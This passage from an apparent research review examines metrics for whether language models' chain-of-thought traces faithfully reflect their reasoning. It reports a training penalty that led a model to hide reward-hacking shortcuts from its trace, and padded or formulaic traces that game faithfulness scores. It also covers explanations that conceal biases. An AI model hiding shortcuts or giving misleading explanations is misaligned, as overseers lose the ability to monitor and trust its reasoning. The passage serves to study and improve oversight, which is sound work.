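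The choice of metric can also reverse a general conclusion. Chen and colleagues found that unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, which might suggest that brevity is a good sign. In the word-insertion tests, asking for more detail makes an explanation more likely to mention an influential word, so longer explanations tend to score better on the counterfactual test, while shorter ones score better on the correlational tests. A test for hidden messages might instead measure how much secret information a model can fit into each page of text. Models trained to be brief could do worse on that measure if they learned to choose every word carefully, although there is no evidence yet that they do. Anyone claiming that one model's reasoning is "more faithful" than another's should therefore name the test they used.

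### A penalty on written reasoning

Google's October 2026 documents for its Gemini 4 Argon model describe a case where training affected the trace directly. According to *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a penalty for reward hacking, where a model gets a good score without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

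Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61% over the training run. But solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the suspicious terms in the traces would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. Researchers could see that the disclosure rate had fallen from 88.8% to 63.6% because they also had evidence of shortcuts from the solutions themselves.

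This was one small run of a model that was not part of any product. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the traces, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline, and Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Rewarding disclosure would also push the trace in the opposite direction. If developers trained a model on the disclosure rate alone, the easiest way for it to score well would be to mention every hint, whether or not it changed the answer. Penalizing false reports would discourage this, but the model might still be truthful only in the cases that the metric covers.

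## Editing a reasoning trace to see whether the answer changes

Hint tests change the question and check whether the trace mentions the change. Researchers can also leave the question alone and edit the trace. A language model produces its answer from the question and the trace, so if the trace matters, some edits should change the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four tests of this kind, and many later metrics are variations on them.

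They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a model with 175 billion parameters. One question states that 30% of "Huhulians" own a TV and that 24% of those own at least four, then asks what share of all Huhulians own at least four. The model's trace multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 and reaches 7.2%, which is one of the options. The tests edit such a trace in different ways:

- Truncation cuts the trace off after each sentence and makes the model answer at once.
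- In the mistake test, another model rewrites one sentence with an error in it, and the original model continues from there.
- In the paraphrase test, another model rewords the beginning of the trace without seeing the question. If the original wording carried a hidden code, accuracy should fall.
- The filler test replaces the trace with rows of dots. If a trace helps only by giving the model more room to compute, dots should help as much as words.

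Truncating a trace and adding mistakes to it are meant to detect post-hoc reasoning, where the model has settled on its answer before it writes the trace. If the reasoning is post-hoc, these edits should not change the answer. In the TV question, the edit changed 24% to 20%, and the model calculated 6%. That was not an option, so it chose 4.67%, although its original answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer. If it had chosen 7.2% again, the test would have counted the trace as post-hoc even though the model had followed the error.

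### Computing the score

Suppose a model writes many five-sentence traces. With no trace at all, it gives the same answer as with the full trace 40% of the time. With one, two, three and four sentences, the figure rises to 50%, 60%, 80% and 90%, and with all five it is 100%. If we plot these points and join them with straight lines, the area under the curve is

$$0.2\times\Big(\tfrac{0.4}{2}+0.5+0.6+0.8+0.9+\tfrac{1.0}{2}\Big)=0.70$$

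The score is the area over the curve, 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. A higher score means the answer depends more on the trace. Lanham and colleagues compute the score separately for each trace length, then average the scores, weighting each by how common that length is.

Truncation scores ranged from 0.44 for algebra word problems to 0.02 for easy science questions. Mistake scores were higher on all eight sets. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, which compared such tests in 2026, gives a likely reason. Truncation tests whether the model needs its trace, while inserting a mistake tests whether a wrong trace constrains what follows, so a model that can answer without a trace can still follow an error in one.

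Paraphrasing the trace barely changed accuracy, and filler dots did not improve it, so Lanham and colleagues found no sign of hidden codes or unstated computation. The result for dots does not hold for newer models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) had warned against extrapolating it to larger models, and *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on maths problems from 45% to 51% when it had to answer without a trace. A trace could therefore help partly because its length gives the model room for computation it does not write down.

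Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure to study model size: how often the answer changes between no trace and a full trace. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, larger models changed their answers less often, and all models changed their answers less often when the sums were easier. Lanham and colleagues suggested that people who need faithful reasoning might have to choose a less capable model.

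### An empty trace with a high score

Suppose a model picks one of four options at random. Its trace is four sentences such as "This needs careful thought", followed by "The answer is B." If we cut the trace anywhere before the last sentence, the model picks at random again and matches its original answer 25% of the time. With the full trace, it copies the letter, so it always matches. The area under the curve is 0.2 × (0.125 + 4 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 0.325, so the score is 1 − 0.325 = 0.675.

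This is more than twice the score in the five-sentence example above, and higher than any truncation score that Lanham and colleagues reported. The padding raises the score, since "The answer is B" alone would score only 0.375. The trace also does well on the mistake test, because changing the letter changes the answer. Ordinary traces may benefit somewhat from the same effect. Lanham and colleagues note that the model almost always stated its answer near the end of the trace, which is why they avoided paraphrasing whole traces.

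The problem is worse when developers train on such scores. *LIFT* (2025) fine-tunes models so that their answers depend more on their reasoning steps, and uses a form of truncation as a separate check. The check scores each step by how much the log-probability of the answer falls when that step and everything after it are removed. In the padded trace, every sentence scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39, because every cut removes the answer letter.

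*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) also proposes rewarding dependence on individual steps, and cites a finding that training only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examines how far metrics agree when developers optimise for them, and recommends using several. Using several is sensible, but it would not help if the same empty trace passed them all.

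### An accurate trace with a low score

Suppose a model can multiply 0.24 by 0.3 without writing anything down, and its trace describes exactly that multiplication. It answers 7.2% wherever we cut the trace, so the score is 0. The model could raise its score only by writing sentences that pull its answer towards another option, at least temporarily. The score is therefore improper as a reward for explanations, because a truthful trace can score lower than a misleading one.

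Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. They present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and admit they had no independent way to find out how the model really reasoned.

Later results suggest that accurate traces do get low scores in practice. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* tested a step-removal metric on about 1,300 labelled traces from *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) and found that it did worse than chance against human labels. When the answer was correct, traces that people considered faithful averaged 0.23 on the metric, while those considered post-hoc averaged 0.41. The paper's explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again. When the answer was wrong, the metric could not separate the two kinds of trace. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found a similar reversal between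 two models, where removing the trace had a smaller effect on the more faithful one.

Researchers can also check whether a model has settled on an answer before it reasons, without editing the text. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations before it had written its trace. The classifiers also worked to some extent on a reasoning model, but attempts to change that model's answer by altering its activations had little success.

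### The link with accuracy

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the model-size experiment with three families of openly available models. They measured how often a model gives the same answer with and without a trace, and counted a higher rate as less faithful. Larger Llama 2 models again looked less faithful. The smallest Pythia models also looked unfaithful, but mainly because they could not do the tasks and kept picking the same letter.

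To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, asked again without a trace, and recorded how often the model picked the same letter as before. They divided the original measure by this rate. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with or without a trace and after any shuffle, so its corrected score is 1/1 = 1. A model that solves every four-option question without a trace also gives the same answer with one, but the right option keeps its letter in only a quarter of shuffles, so its corrected score is 1/0.25 = 4.

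After this correction, accuracy accounted for 74% of the variance in the scores, up from 2.5%. Bentham and colleagues conclude that the measure is too crude and reject the idea that a more accurate model is automatically less faithful.

Some of that 74% probably comes from the correction. A model that knows the answer chooses it again when its letter changes, so the divisor gets smaller as accuracy rises. Lanham and colleagues' original results are better evidence for the objection because they involve no correction. Across the eight sets of questions, the correlation between the truncation score and the model's accuracy without a trace is −0.94.

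Lanham and colleagues had already suggested that capable models rely less on their traces because they can answer without them, which fits these numbers. If so, the score does measure reliance on the trace, and the disagreement is over whether low reliance should count as unfaithfulness.

### Unlearning a reasoning step

Deleting a sentence from a trace does not remove any knowledge from the model. Bentham and colleagues suspected that capable models store the content of their traces in their weights, and they suggested editing the weights instead of the trace.

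In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) split each reasoning trace into sentences. For each sentence, they trained a copy of the model to make that sentence less likely, then asked the copy the question without a reasoning trace. If any copy gave a different answer from the original model, they counted the trace as faithful.

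The unlearning experiments covered 16 combinations of four models and four sets of questions. Across these combinations, between 22% and 71% of the traces counted as faithful under the unlearning test, compared with 16% to 65% under the mistake test. The unlearning figure was higher in 12 of the 16. The experiments included only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a trace, so Bentham and colleagues' uncorrected measure would have counted all of these traces as unfaithful.

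Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds. An unchanged answer can mean that the trace was unfaithful, that the unlearning failed, or that the model had another way to reach the answer.

The figures could also be too high, because a trace passes if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer, so longer traces have more chances to pass by accident. The retrained copies changed about 3% of their answers to other questions from the same set. If unlearning an irrelevant sentence had the same effect on the question under test, a five-sentence trace would pass by accident about 14% of the time. Stronger unlearning changed more answers, with a correlation of 0.94. Tutek and colleagues take this as evidence that the traces are faithful, but it also means that the score depends on the strength of the unlearning.

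A trace with no real reasoning might also pass this test. In one of the paper's examples, unlearning the sentence that stated the conclusion made the model less likely to choose that answer, as one would expect from training against it. People's ratings of how well each step supported the answer had a correlation of only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning that step.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies unlearning to traces that a hint test had labelled unfaithful and argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

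### Edits with a predicted answer

An answer can change after an edit because the edit confused the model. A stricter test checks whether the new answer is the one the edit should produce. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), the model first writes an intermediate structure, and a fixed rule determines which decision should follow from it. The model's decision has to match its own structure, and then an edited version. For example, a lending model might write "high debt: yes; short history: no", under a rule that either one means refusal. If researchers changed the first entry to "no", only an approval would count as a success.

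Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, apply a similar standard to the model's internal activations. Their questions require two to six lookups among made-up names, and the model writes down each result. For each step, they run the model on altered facts that lead to a different name. They then copy the activations for that name into the original run at one layer and check whether the final answer switches to the one the new name implies.

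Inserting activations switched the answer of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, as predicted in 76.9% of cases, compared with about 11% when the activations were inserted in a random place. Editing the name in the text switched the answer in 88.2% of cases. The gap between the two methods was about 20 points for the easiest questions and 7 for the hardest. A smaller model did worse on the activation test, falling from 68% with two lookups to 30% with six.

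Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates faithfulness, but their own method could account for some of the gap. When they used it to replace the relevant fact in the prompt, the answer switched in only 83% of cases, so the method misses some real dependence. The original name also stays in the text, where it remains available to earlier layers.

Removing one of two steps has no effect if the other is enough to produce the answer, as with the applicant's high debt and short credit history. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) therefore tests each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with small errors added to the numbers in those steps. It calls a step "decorative" if it has little effect on the answer.

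### Comparing metrics on edited models

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* compares several of these tests on explanations whose faithfulness is supposed to be known. Take the question "Is Rihanna a singer?" The researchers give one copy of a model the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and another copy the false fact that Rihanna is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful to one copy and unfaithful to the other. (Chan and colleagues had paired real attributions with random numbers, but random words would not make a coherent explanation.)

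The table shows how often each metric gave the faithful explanation the higher score, across two models and four tasks. Guessing would give 0.50. CC-SHAP checks whether the same input words contributed to the answer and to the explanation.

| Metric | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, applied to traces | 0.32 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Mistake | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
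| Filler | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Truncation | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Counterfactual test (inserted words) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, with scores significantly above chance in five of the eight cases. CC-SHAP's average was higher only because of one score of 0.94. On the task that required several reasoning steps, no metric was significantly better than chance.

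The counterfactual test's scores of 0 make it look worse than it is. The test marks each explanation as a pass or a fail, so the two explanations in a pair can easily get the same mark, and the comparison counts ties as failures. A metric that tied on every pair would score 0, although it would be no worse than guessing. Ties probably also explain much of the advantage of metrics based on probabilities. On the fact-checking task, truncation scored 0.75 when it used the change in probability and 0.03 when it recorded only whether the answer changed.

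The edits are also questionable. In the main experiments, the researchers put the false facts in the prompt, so the "edited" model was the same model with different instructions. When they changed the weights of one model instead, filler's score on fact-checking fell from 0.82 to 0.46 and truncation's from 0.75 to 0.48. They also checked whether each edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. On the analogy task, where CC-SHAP scored 0.94, this happened less than half the time, which casts doubt on that task's labels.

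Tests that alter the trace might do no better than chance, even with perfect edits. For example, "Rihanna is a researcher" and "Rihanna is a lawyer" both imply that the answer is "no", so deleting either sentence could have the same effect on the answer, whichever fact the researchers had given the model.

### Whether the model uses the trace and whether the trace is true

Editing a trace shows whether it affects the answer, but not what led the model to write it. Suppose a language model that assesses loans is biased against one postcode. The postcode leads it to write "This applicant's debt is too high", and that sentence leads it to refuse the loan. If we delete the sentence or change "too high" to "low", the model approves the loan. The trace therefore scores well on both the truncation test and the added-mistake test, even though the model would have approved an applicant with the same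 debt and a different postcode.

*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) studied small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. When a cue in the question changed the answer, traces that never mentioned the cue often guided the model towards the cued answer. Traces that did mention the cue did not always influence the answer. A trace's influence on the answer is therefore not reliable evidence that the trace is accurate.

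Knowing whether a model relies on its trace is still useful. A user who corrects a wrong figure in a trace needs to know whether the answer will change. Developers who want to reduce costs can look for steps that have no effect, and *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) proposes measuring efficiency alongside faithfulness. Reliance also matters for monitoring, because an overseer is more likely to catch a harmful plan if the model must write down the steps to carry it out.

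An auditor who wants to know why the bank refused a loan must instead change the application and check whether the model behaves as the trace implies. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* concludes that traces are better for flagging unreliable outputs than for certifying that outputs are correct or well justified. An obvious error in a trace the model relies on is a good reason to doubt the answer. But the sentence about debt contains no obvious error, so an auditor would discover the bias only by changing the postcode.

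## Explanations scored by how well a reader predicts the model

Simulation tests turn the auditor's method of changing the input into a score. A reader sees an input, the model's answer and the explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a changed input. A faithful explanation should make those predictions more accurate. The reader can be a person but is usually another language model. Nobody has to decide whether the explanation "mentions" a particular factor.

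Early versions of the test asked the reader to predict the answer being explained, so an explanation could succeed by stating that answer.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, point out that a reader can predict an answer without a good explanation, either because the answer is obvious from the question or because the explanation reveals it. Their reader was a small language model, T5, which they trained to predict another model's answers from the question, the explanation or both.

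To deal with obvious answers, they subtract the reader's accuracy when it sees only the question. To deal with giveaways, they sort the explanations into two groups. An explanation "leaks" if the reader can predict the answer from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score is then

$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(g_{\text{leaking}}+g_{\text{not leaking}}\big)$$

where *g* is the gain in the reader's accuracy from adding the explanation to the question, averaged within each group.

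Adjusting for leakage changes the results a great deal. On a set of sentence pairs, one system's explanations let the reader predict 99.97% of answers but scored only 4.3 points, the same as explanations written by people. Another system's explanations let the reader predict 93.7% of answers but scored −15.8, because the ones that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the reader.

By the reader's estimate, about 97% of people's explanations leaked on the sentence pairs and about 85% on a set of commonsense questions, so leaking is not a fault in itself. But the formula gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight, so the roughly 3% that did not leak on the sentence pairs determine half of the score there.

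The formula also still rewards explanations that only restate the answer. Suppose a reader predicts the model correctly 70% of the time from the question alone. The model states its chosen answer, such as "The answer is B", as the explanation for 99% of questions and leaves the rest blank. In the leaking group, the reader's accuracy rises from 70% to 100%, a gain of 30 points. The gain in the other group is zero, so the score averages to about 15 points.

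Hase and colleagues trained models on a related objective that rewarded explanations for helping the reader and penalised them for leaking the answer. With their more stable training method, only one of four changes in the score was statistically significant. They also asked crowdworkers to rate explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

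Two later metrics for free-text explanations, REV and RORA, also discount explanations that merely give away the label. But all three metrics score an explanation only on the answer it was written for, and an applicant usually wants to know what the model would do with a different application.

### Asking about a different input

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested how well explanations help a reader predict a model's answers to counterfactual questions. In their main example, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explains that people in a Muslim-majority country seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answers that it is not hard to find there. The explanation is sensible and factually correct, but it gives the reader a false idea of how the model answers questions.

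They had language models write up to ten such questions for each explanation. Human readers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer, using their own general knowledge where the explanation left something out. Precision is the share of implied answers that match the model's actual answers. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions, so more varied questions score higher.

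On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4, where chance would give 50%. Writing the explanation before the answer made no clear difference. As a check, the researchers forced a model to defend the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision was almost uncorrelated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01, compared with 0.39 between two people's plausibility ratings), so training models to write explanations that people like would probably not make the explanations more precise.

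Restating the answer gives the reader little help on a new question, but this design has a different weakness. The question writers work from the explanation, and the researchers drop the roughly 40% of questions for which it implies no answer. The explanation therefore strongly influences which questions are used to test it. If it mentions that birds have feathers, a question might be whether penguins have feathers. The reader predicts "yes", the model answers "yes", and precision goes up. The reader would have made the same prediction without the explanation, but precision includes no baseline to account for this.

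ALMANACS, a simulatability benchmark by Mills, Su and colleagues, scores predictions by comparing probability distributions instead of single answers, so a reader can get credit for recognizing when the model assigns similar probabilities to different answers.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* combines counterfactual questions with a baseline. Each reader predicts the model's answer to a changed input twice. The first time, it sees the original input and the model's answer to it. The second time, it also sees the explanation. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is

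$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

where *A* is the reader's accuracy. A score of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they made no difference, and a negative score means that they did harm.

The inputs are descriptions of people or situations from seven well-known datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every question has two possible answers. Except in the moral dilemmas, the changed input is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. This avoids the impossible cases that automatic edits can produce, such as a company executive on an entry-level salary, and keeps the questions close to the explanation. With more distant questions, such as those Chen and colleagues used, a reader may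 have to guess what else the model has learned. For example, an explanation that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea is little help in predicting whether the model will say a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill.

The experiment covered 18 models, 7,000 pairs of inputs and five readers. Explanations helped readers predict every model, with an NSG between 11.0% (Qwen 3 0.6B) and 36.5% (Gemma 3 4B). The table shows six of the models. Its last column gives the share of explanations for which all five readers predicted the model incorrectly.

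| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG | All five readers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% | 5.8% |
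| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models did worst, but above a modest size there was no consistent link between a model's strength and its score. For the Qwen models, explanations written for the user scored higher than reasoning traces, which were more than five times as long.

The paper calls the cases in the last column "highly misleading". In one, GPT-5.2 must choose whether a self-driving car hits a barrier, killing four men inside, or swerves into four women on a crossing. It chooses the barrier and explains that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving. When the sexes are swapped, it swerves. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicts that a white woman who has never married earns more than $50,000, citing mainly her job as a manager. It gives the opposite answer for a divorced black woman with the same job, although its explanation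 mentioned neither race nor marital status. Such cases were not typical. In the income dataset, changing race or sex did not make a misleading explanation more likely, while changing education or occupation did.

The label "highly misleading" is a little strong, because the count includes pairs that the readers would have got wrong without any explanation. It also includes pairs where the model's answer was a matter of chance, since each model answered each question only once.

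Randomness in a model's answers also limits its maximum NSG. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of an ideal reader who always predicts the model's most common answer. That reader would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall.

NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means readers would have predicted its choices better if they had ignored its explanations.

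### Borrowed explanations

An explanation might help the reader without containing anything specific to the model. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same original answer. They used the three strongest models in each family and excluded readers related to the model or the writer of the explanation.

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with borrowed explanations | Difference (points) |
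|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanations did better in every family, by statistically significant margins. The paper concludes that models have knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. Access to a hidden reasoning trace can't fully explain the difference, because the Gemma models don't write one and their own explanations still did better.

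One example makes this reading quite persuasive. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predict that an employee will soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasizes that she has only just joined, and Sonnet's emphasizes her low salary for her age and education. When the input is changed so that she has a postgraduate degree and has been there for three to five years, GPT-5.2 predicts that she will stay, but Sonnet still predicts that she will leave. All five readers predicted both new answers correctly from the models' own explanations, and got both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

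But such cases are rare enough that borrowed explanations get 88–95% of the score. Baseline accuracy is about 72%, so a difference of 1.7 to 4.3 points in NSG means roughly 5 to 12 more correct predictions per thousand.

The implications for faithfulness depend on why borrowed explanations work so well. The models may reason alike. If two models both refuse a loan because of high debt, either model's explanation is also true of the other, and the shared part of the score reflects faithfulness too.

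Another possibility is that almost any explanation reduces a common error. Without an explanation, readers often predicted that the model's answer would change when it stayed the same. An argument for the original answer makes a change seem less likely, whoever wrote the argument. With explanations, the reader gpt-oss-20b's rate of this error fell from 35.4% to 18.2%, and its overall accuracy rose by 10.9 points. If the models' answers stayed the same in more than about 63% of pairs, the drop in this error would account for the entire gain.

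The true figure for faithfulness therefore lies between the small difference and the full score. A stricter control would use only pairs where the two models answer the changed input differently, as in the employee example, so that shared reasons can't help a borrowed explanation. Telling readers in advance how often the model changes its answer would also help, because an explanation could then not score higher just by conveying that rate.

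The comparison doesn't settle whether models introspect, either. A model whose decisions depend on salary may mention salary whenever it discusses an employee, even when it explains a decision it didn't make. That would give its explanations an advantage without any introspection. This matters little to an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision, as long as the explanation carries information about that particular model.

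### What accuracy and normalisation reward

NSG counts correct predictions, so, like accuracy as a score for weather forecasts, it doesn't measure whether the stated probabilities are right. Suppose a language model that assesses loans would approve a changed application 55% of the time, but its explanation describes approval as almost certain. A reader who predicts approval is right 55% of the time. The reader would have made the same prediction, with the same accuracy, if the explanation had truthfully described a close decision that leans towards approval.

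Suppose the reader could state a probability. The exaggerated explanation leads it to say 95%, which has an expected squared error of 0.55 × 0.05² + 0.45 × 0.95² = 0.41. The truthful one leads it to say 55%, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. NSG does not measure this difference, so it cannot distinguish a model that approves 55% of the time from one that approves 95%.

The paper acknowledges the problem. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily because the instructions forced it to choose. To check this, the researchers would have had to ask it the same question many times. They suggest doing so and comparing the distribution of the model's answers with that of the reader's predictions.

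Dividing by the room for improvement causes a separate problem, because a developer can change the baseline accuracy by changing the model's behaviour. The division is harmless if the baseline is fixed, since NSG then ranks explanations in the same order as accuracy does. The first row below is an ordinary model, and the other two are altered versions of it.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG |
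|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 80% | 10 | 33% |
| More predictable where readers were wrong either way | 85% | 95% | 10 | 67% |
| Follows an extra arbitrary rule, which it discloses | 50% | 80% | 30 | 60% |

In the second row, the developer has changed the model's answers on 15% of the inputs to what readers expected. The same explanations correct the same number of predictions, but NSG doubles because there are fewer errors left to correct. In the third row, the model reverses its decision on half of the applications based on a pointless rule, such as whether the reference number is even. Readers can't guess this, so their accuracy stays at 70% on one half but falls to 30% on the other, which gives a baseline of 50%. The explanation states the rule, which restores the lost accuracy. NSG is nearly double its value in the first row, although readers end up no better at predicting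 the model and the model makes worse decisions. Leaving out the division would not help here, since the plain gain triples.

The choice of baseline affects rankings of real models. Gemini 3 Pro's explanations add slightly more accuracy than Gemini 3 Flash's (8.1 points against 7.8), but Flash has the higher NSG because its baseline is higher. Both differences are within the margin of error. Qwen 3 0.6B is a clearer case. It gives almost every input the same answer, so a reader who has seen one answer can predict most of the others. It has the lowest NSG of the 18 models, but it showed the largest gain in the Qwen family under a different baseline, in which readers saw only the changed input.

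Gneiting and Raftery's warning about skill scores applies here because skill scores also divide by the performance of a reference forecast. The score is safe for comparing two explanations of one unaltered model, but not for comparing models or training a model.

### How the questions are made and who answers them

The size of the gain also depends on how researchers construct the changed inputs. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared seven methods on the same set of factual questions. Three used language models to write new questions, as Chen and colleagues had done. The other four made controlled edits:

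- reversing an assumption in the question
- swapping a key word for a related one
- changing a quantity, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- adding background facts

The method that gave the largest gain varied. With a weaker language model as the reader, swapping a word usually helped most. With a stronger reader, changing a quantity was among the best methods, and adding background facts was much less useful because that reader already did well on those questions without an explanation. On average, explanations raised the weaker reader's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger reader's by about 15.

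These gains are much larger than those in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, and some of the difference may come from the scoring. On questions with added facts, the weaker reader's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, worse than guessing. Readers could decline to predict, and those cases probably counted as errors. If so, an explanation could raise the score by making the reader more willing to guess.

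Hong and Roth also tested 28 people. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The paper treats both increases as benefits, but the combination is worrying because people became much more certain while hardly becoming more accurate. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction after reading a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to the new question. For example, an explanation that compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs led one participant to assume the model would call police work dangerous.

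The language model readers agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. A high score from a language model reader is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would help an applicant or an auditor.

### Training on the reader's success

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) trains models to write traces from which a reader can predict their behaviour. In the main experiments, the original question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the changed question omits it. A reader sees the trace and predicts the model's answer to the changed question. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites the trace to state how the cue affected it. Training then makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely. The model can still defer to professors as long as the trace discloses this.

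The score is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the reader detects that a cue changed the answer, and how often it correctly concludes that a cue did not. Traces that always attribute the answer to the cue score zero, as do traces that never mention it. A model therefore can't maximise this score by always saying that the cue changed its answer, as it can with a disclosure rate.

The score rose by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On sentence pairs, the reader detected 87% of the cues that had changed an answer, up from 12%, and raised false alarms less than 3% of the time. The improvement carried over to new cues and subjects, and accuracy on the questions usually changed by no more than two points. Simply asking models to be faithful helped much less.

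Training only slightly raised the score for cues against an option, such as a comment that marks it as incorrect. That score rose from 53% to 57%, while the score for ordinary cues rose from 34% to 72% in the same model.

Results were also much weaker when a language model wrote varied questions on related topics. The reader's accuracy rose by about two points on four sets of questions and not at all on a fifth, a broad test of knowledge. On two of the four, a reader who saw only the model's answers also improved, so the gain there came from changes in the answers rather than from better traces. This is a milder form of the effect in the second row of the table of altered models.

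The third row also has a real counterpart in Hase and Potts, who give extra weight to traces that correct a reader who would otherwise have mispredicted the model. Such corrections usually happen only when a cue has changed the model's answer, which readers rarely expect, so the extra weight also rewards the model for following cues. They report that a weight above five can make cues more influential, and they chose five because it kept that influence roughly constant in large models.

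They did not test specifically for degenerate explanations, but the new traces follow a formula. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her without citing her opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, wrote that it would normally answer "yes", and then wrote that it would change its answer to match her view. The rewriting instructions prescribe arguing first for the answer the model gives without the cue and then announcing the switch.

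Such a trace contains some true information, since the model would have answered differently without the cue. But it helps the reader by stating the answer to the test question, much as the early explanations did. The model can do this because the test always removes the cue it can see. When the researchers instead put the cue in the changed question, the model had to guess in advance which cue to discuss. A trace about one kind of cue did not help the reader if the test used another.

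## A strictly proper faithfulness score, built and tested

Simulation tests usually count correct predictions, and in some the explanation influences which questions the reader gets. Forecasters have remedies for both problems. The score below was built for this report from those remedies and has so far been tested only on a worked example. It resembles a training objective that *Self-CTRL* (2026) suggests, which scores an explanation by how well an outside reader can use it to predict a language model's behaviour.

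### How the score works

An evaluator chooses a reader and announces the comparison distribution ν. Then:

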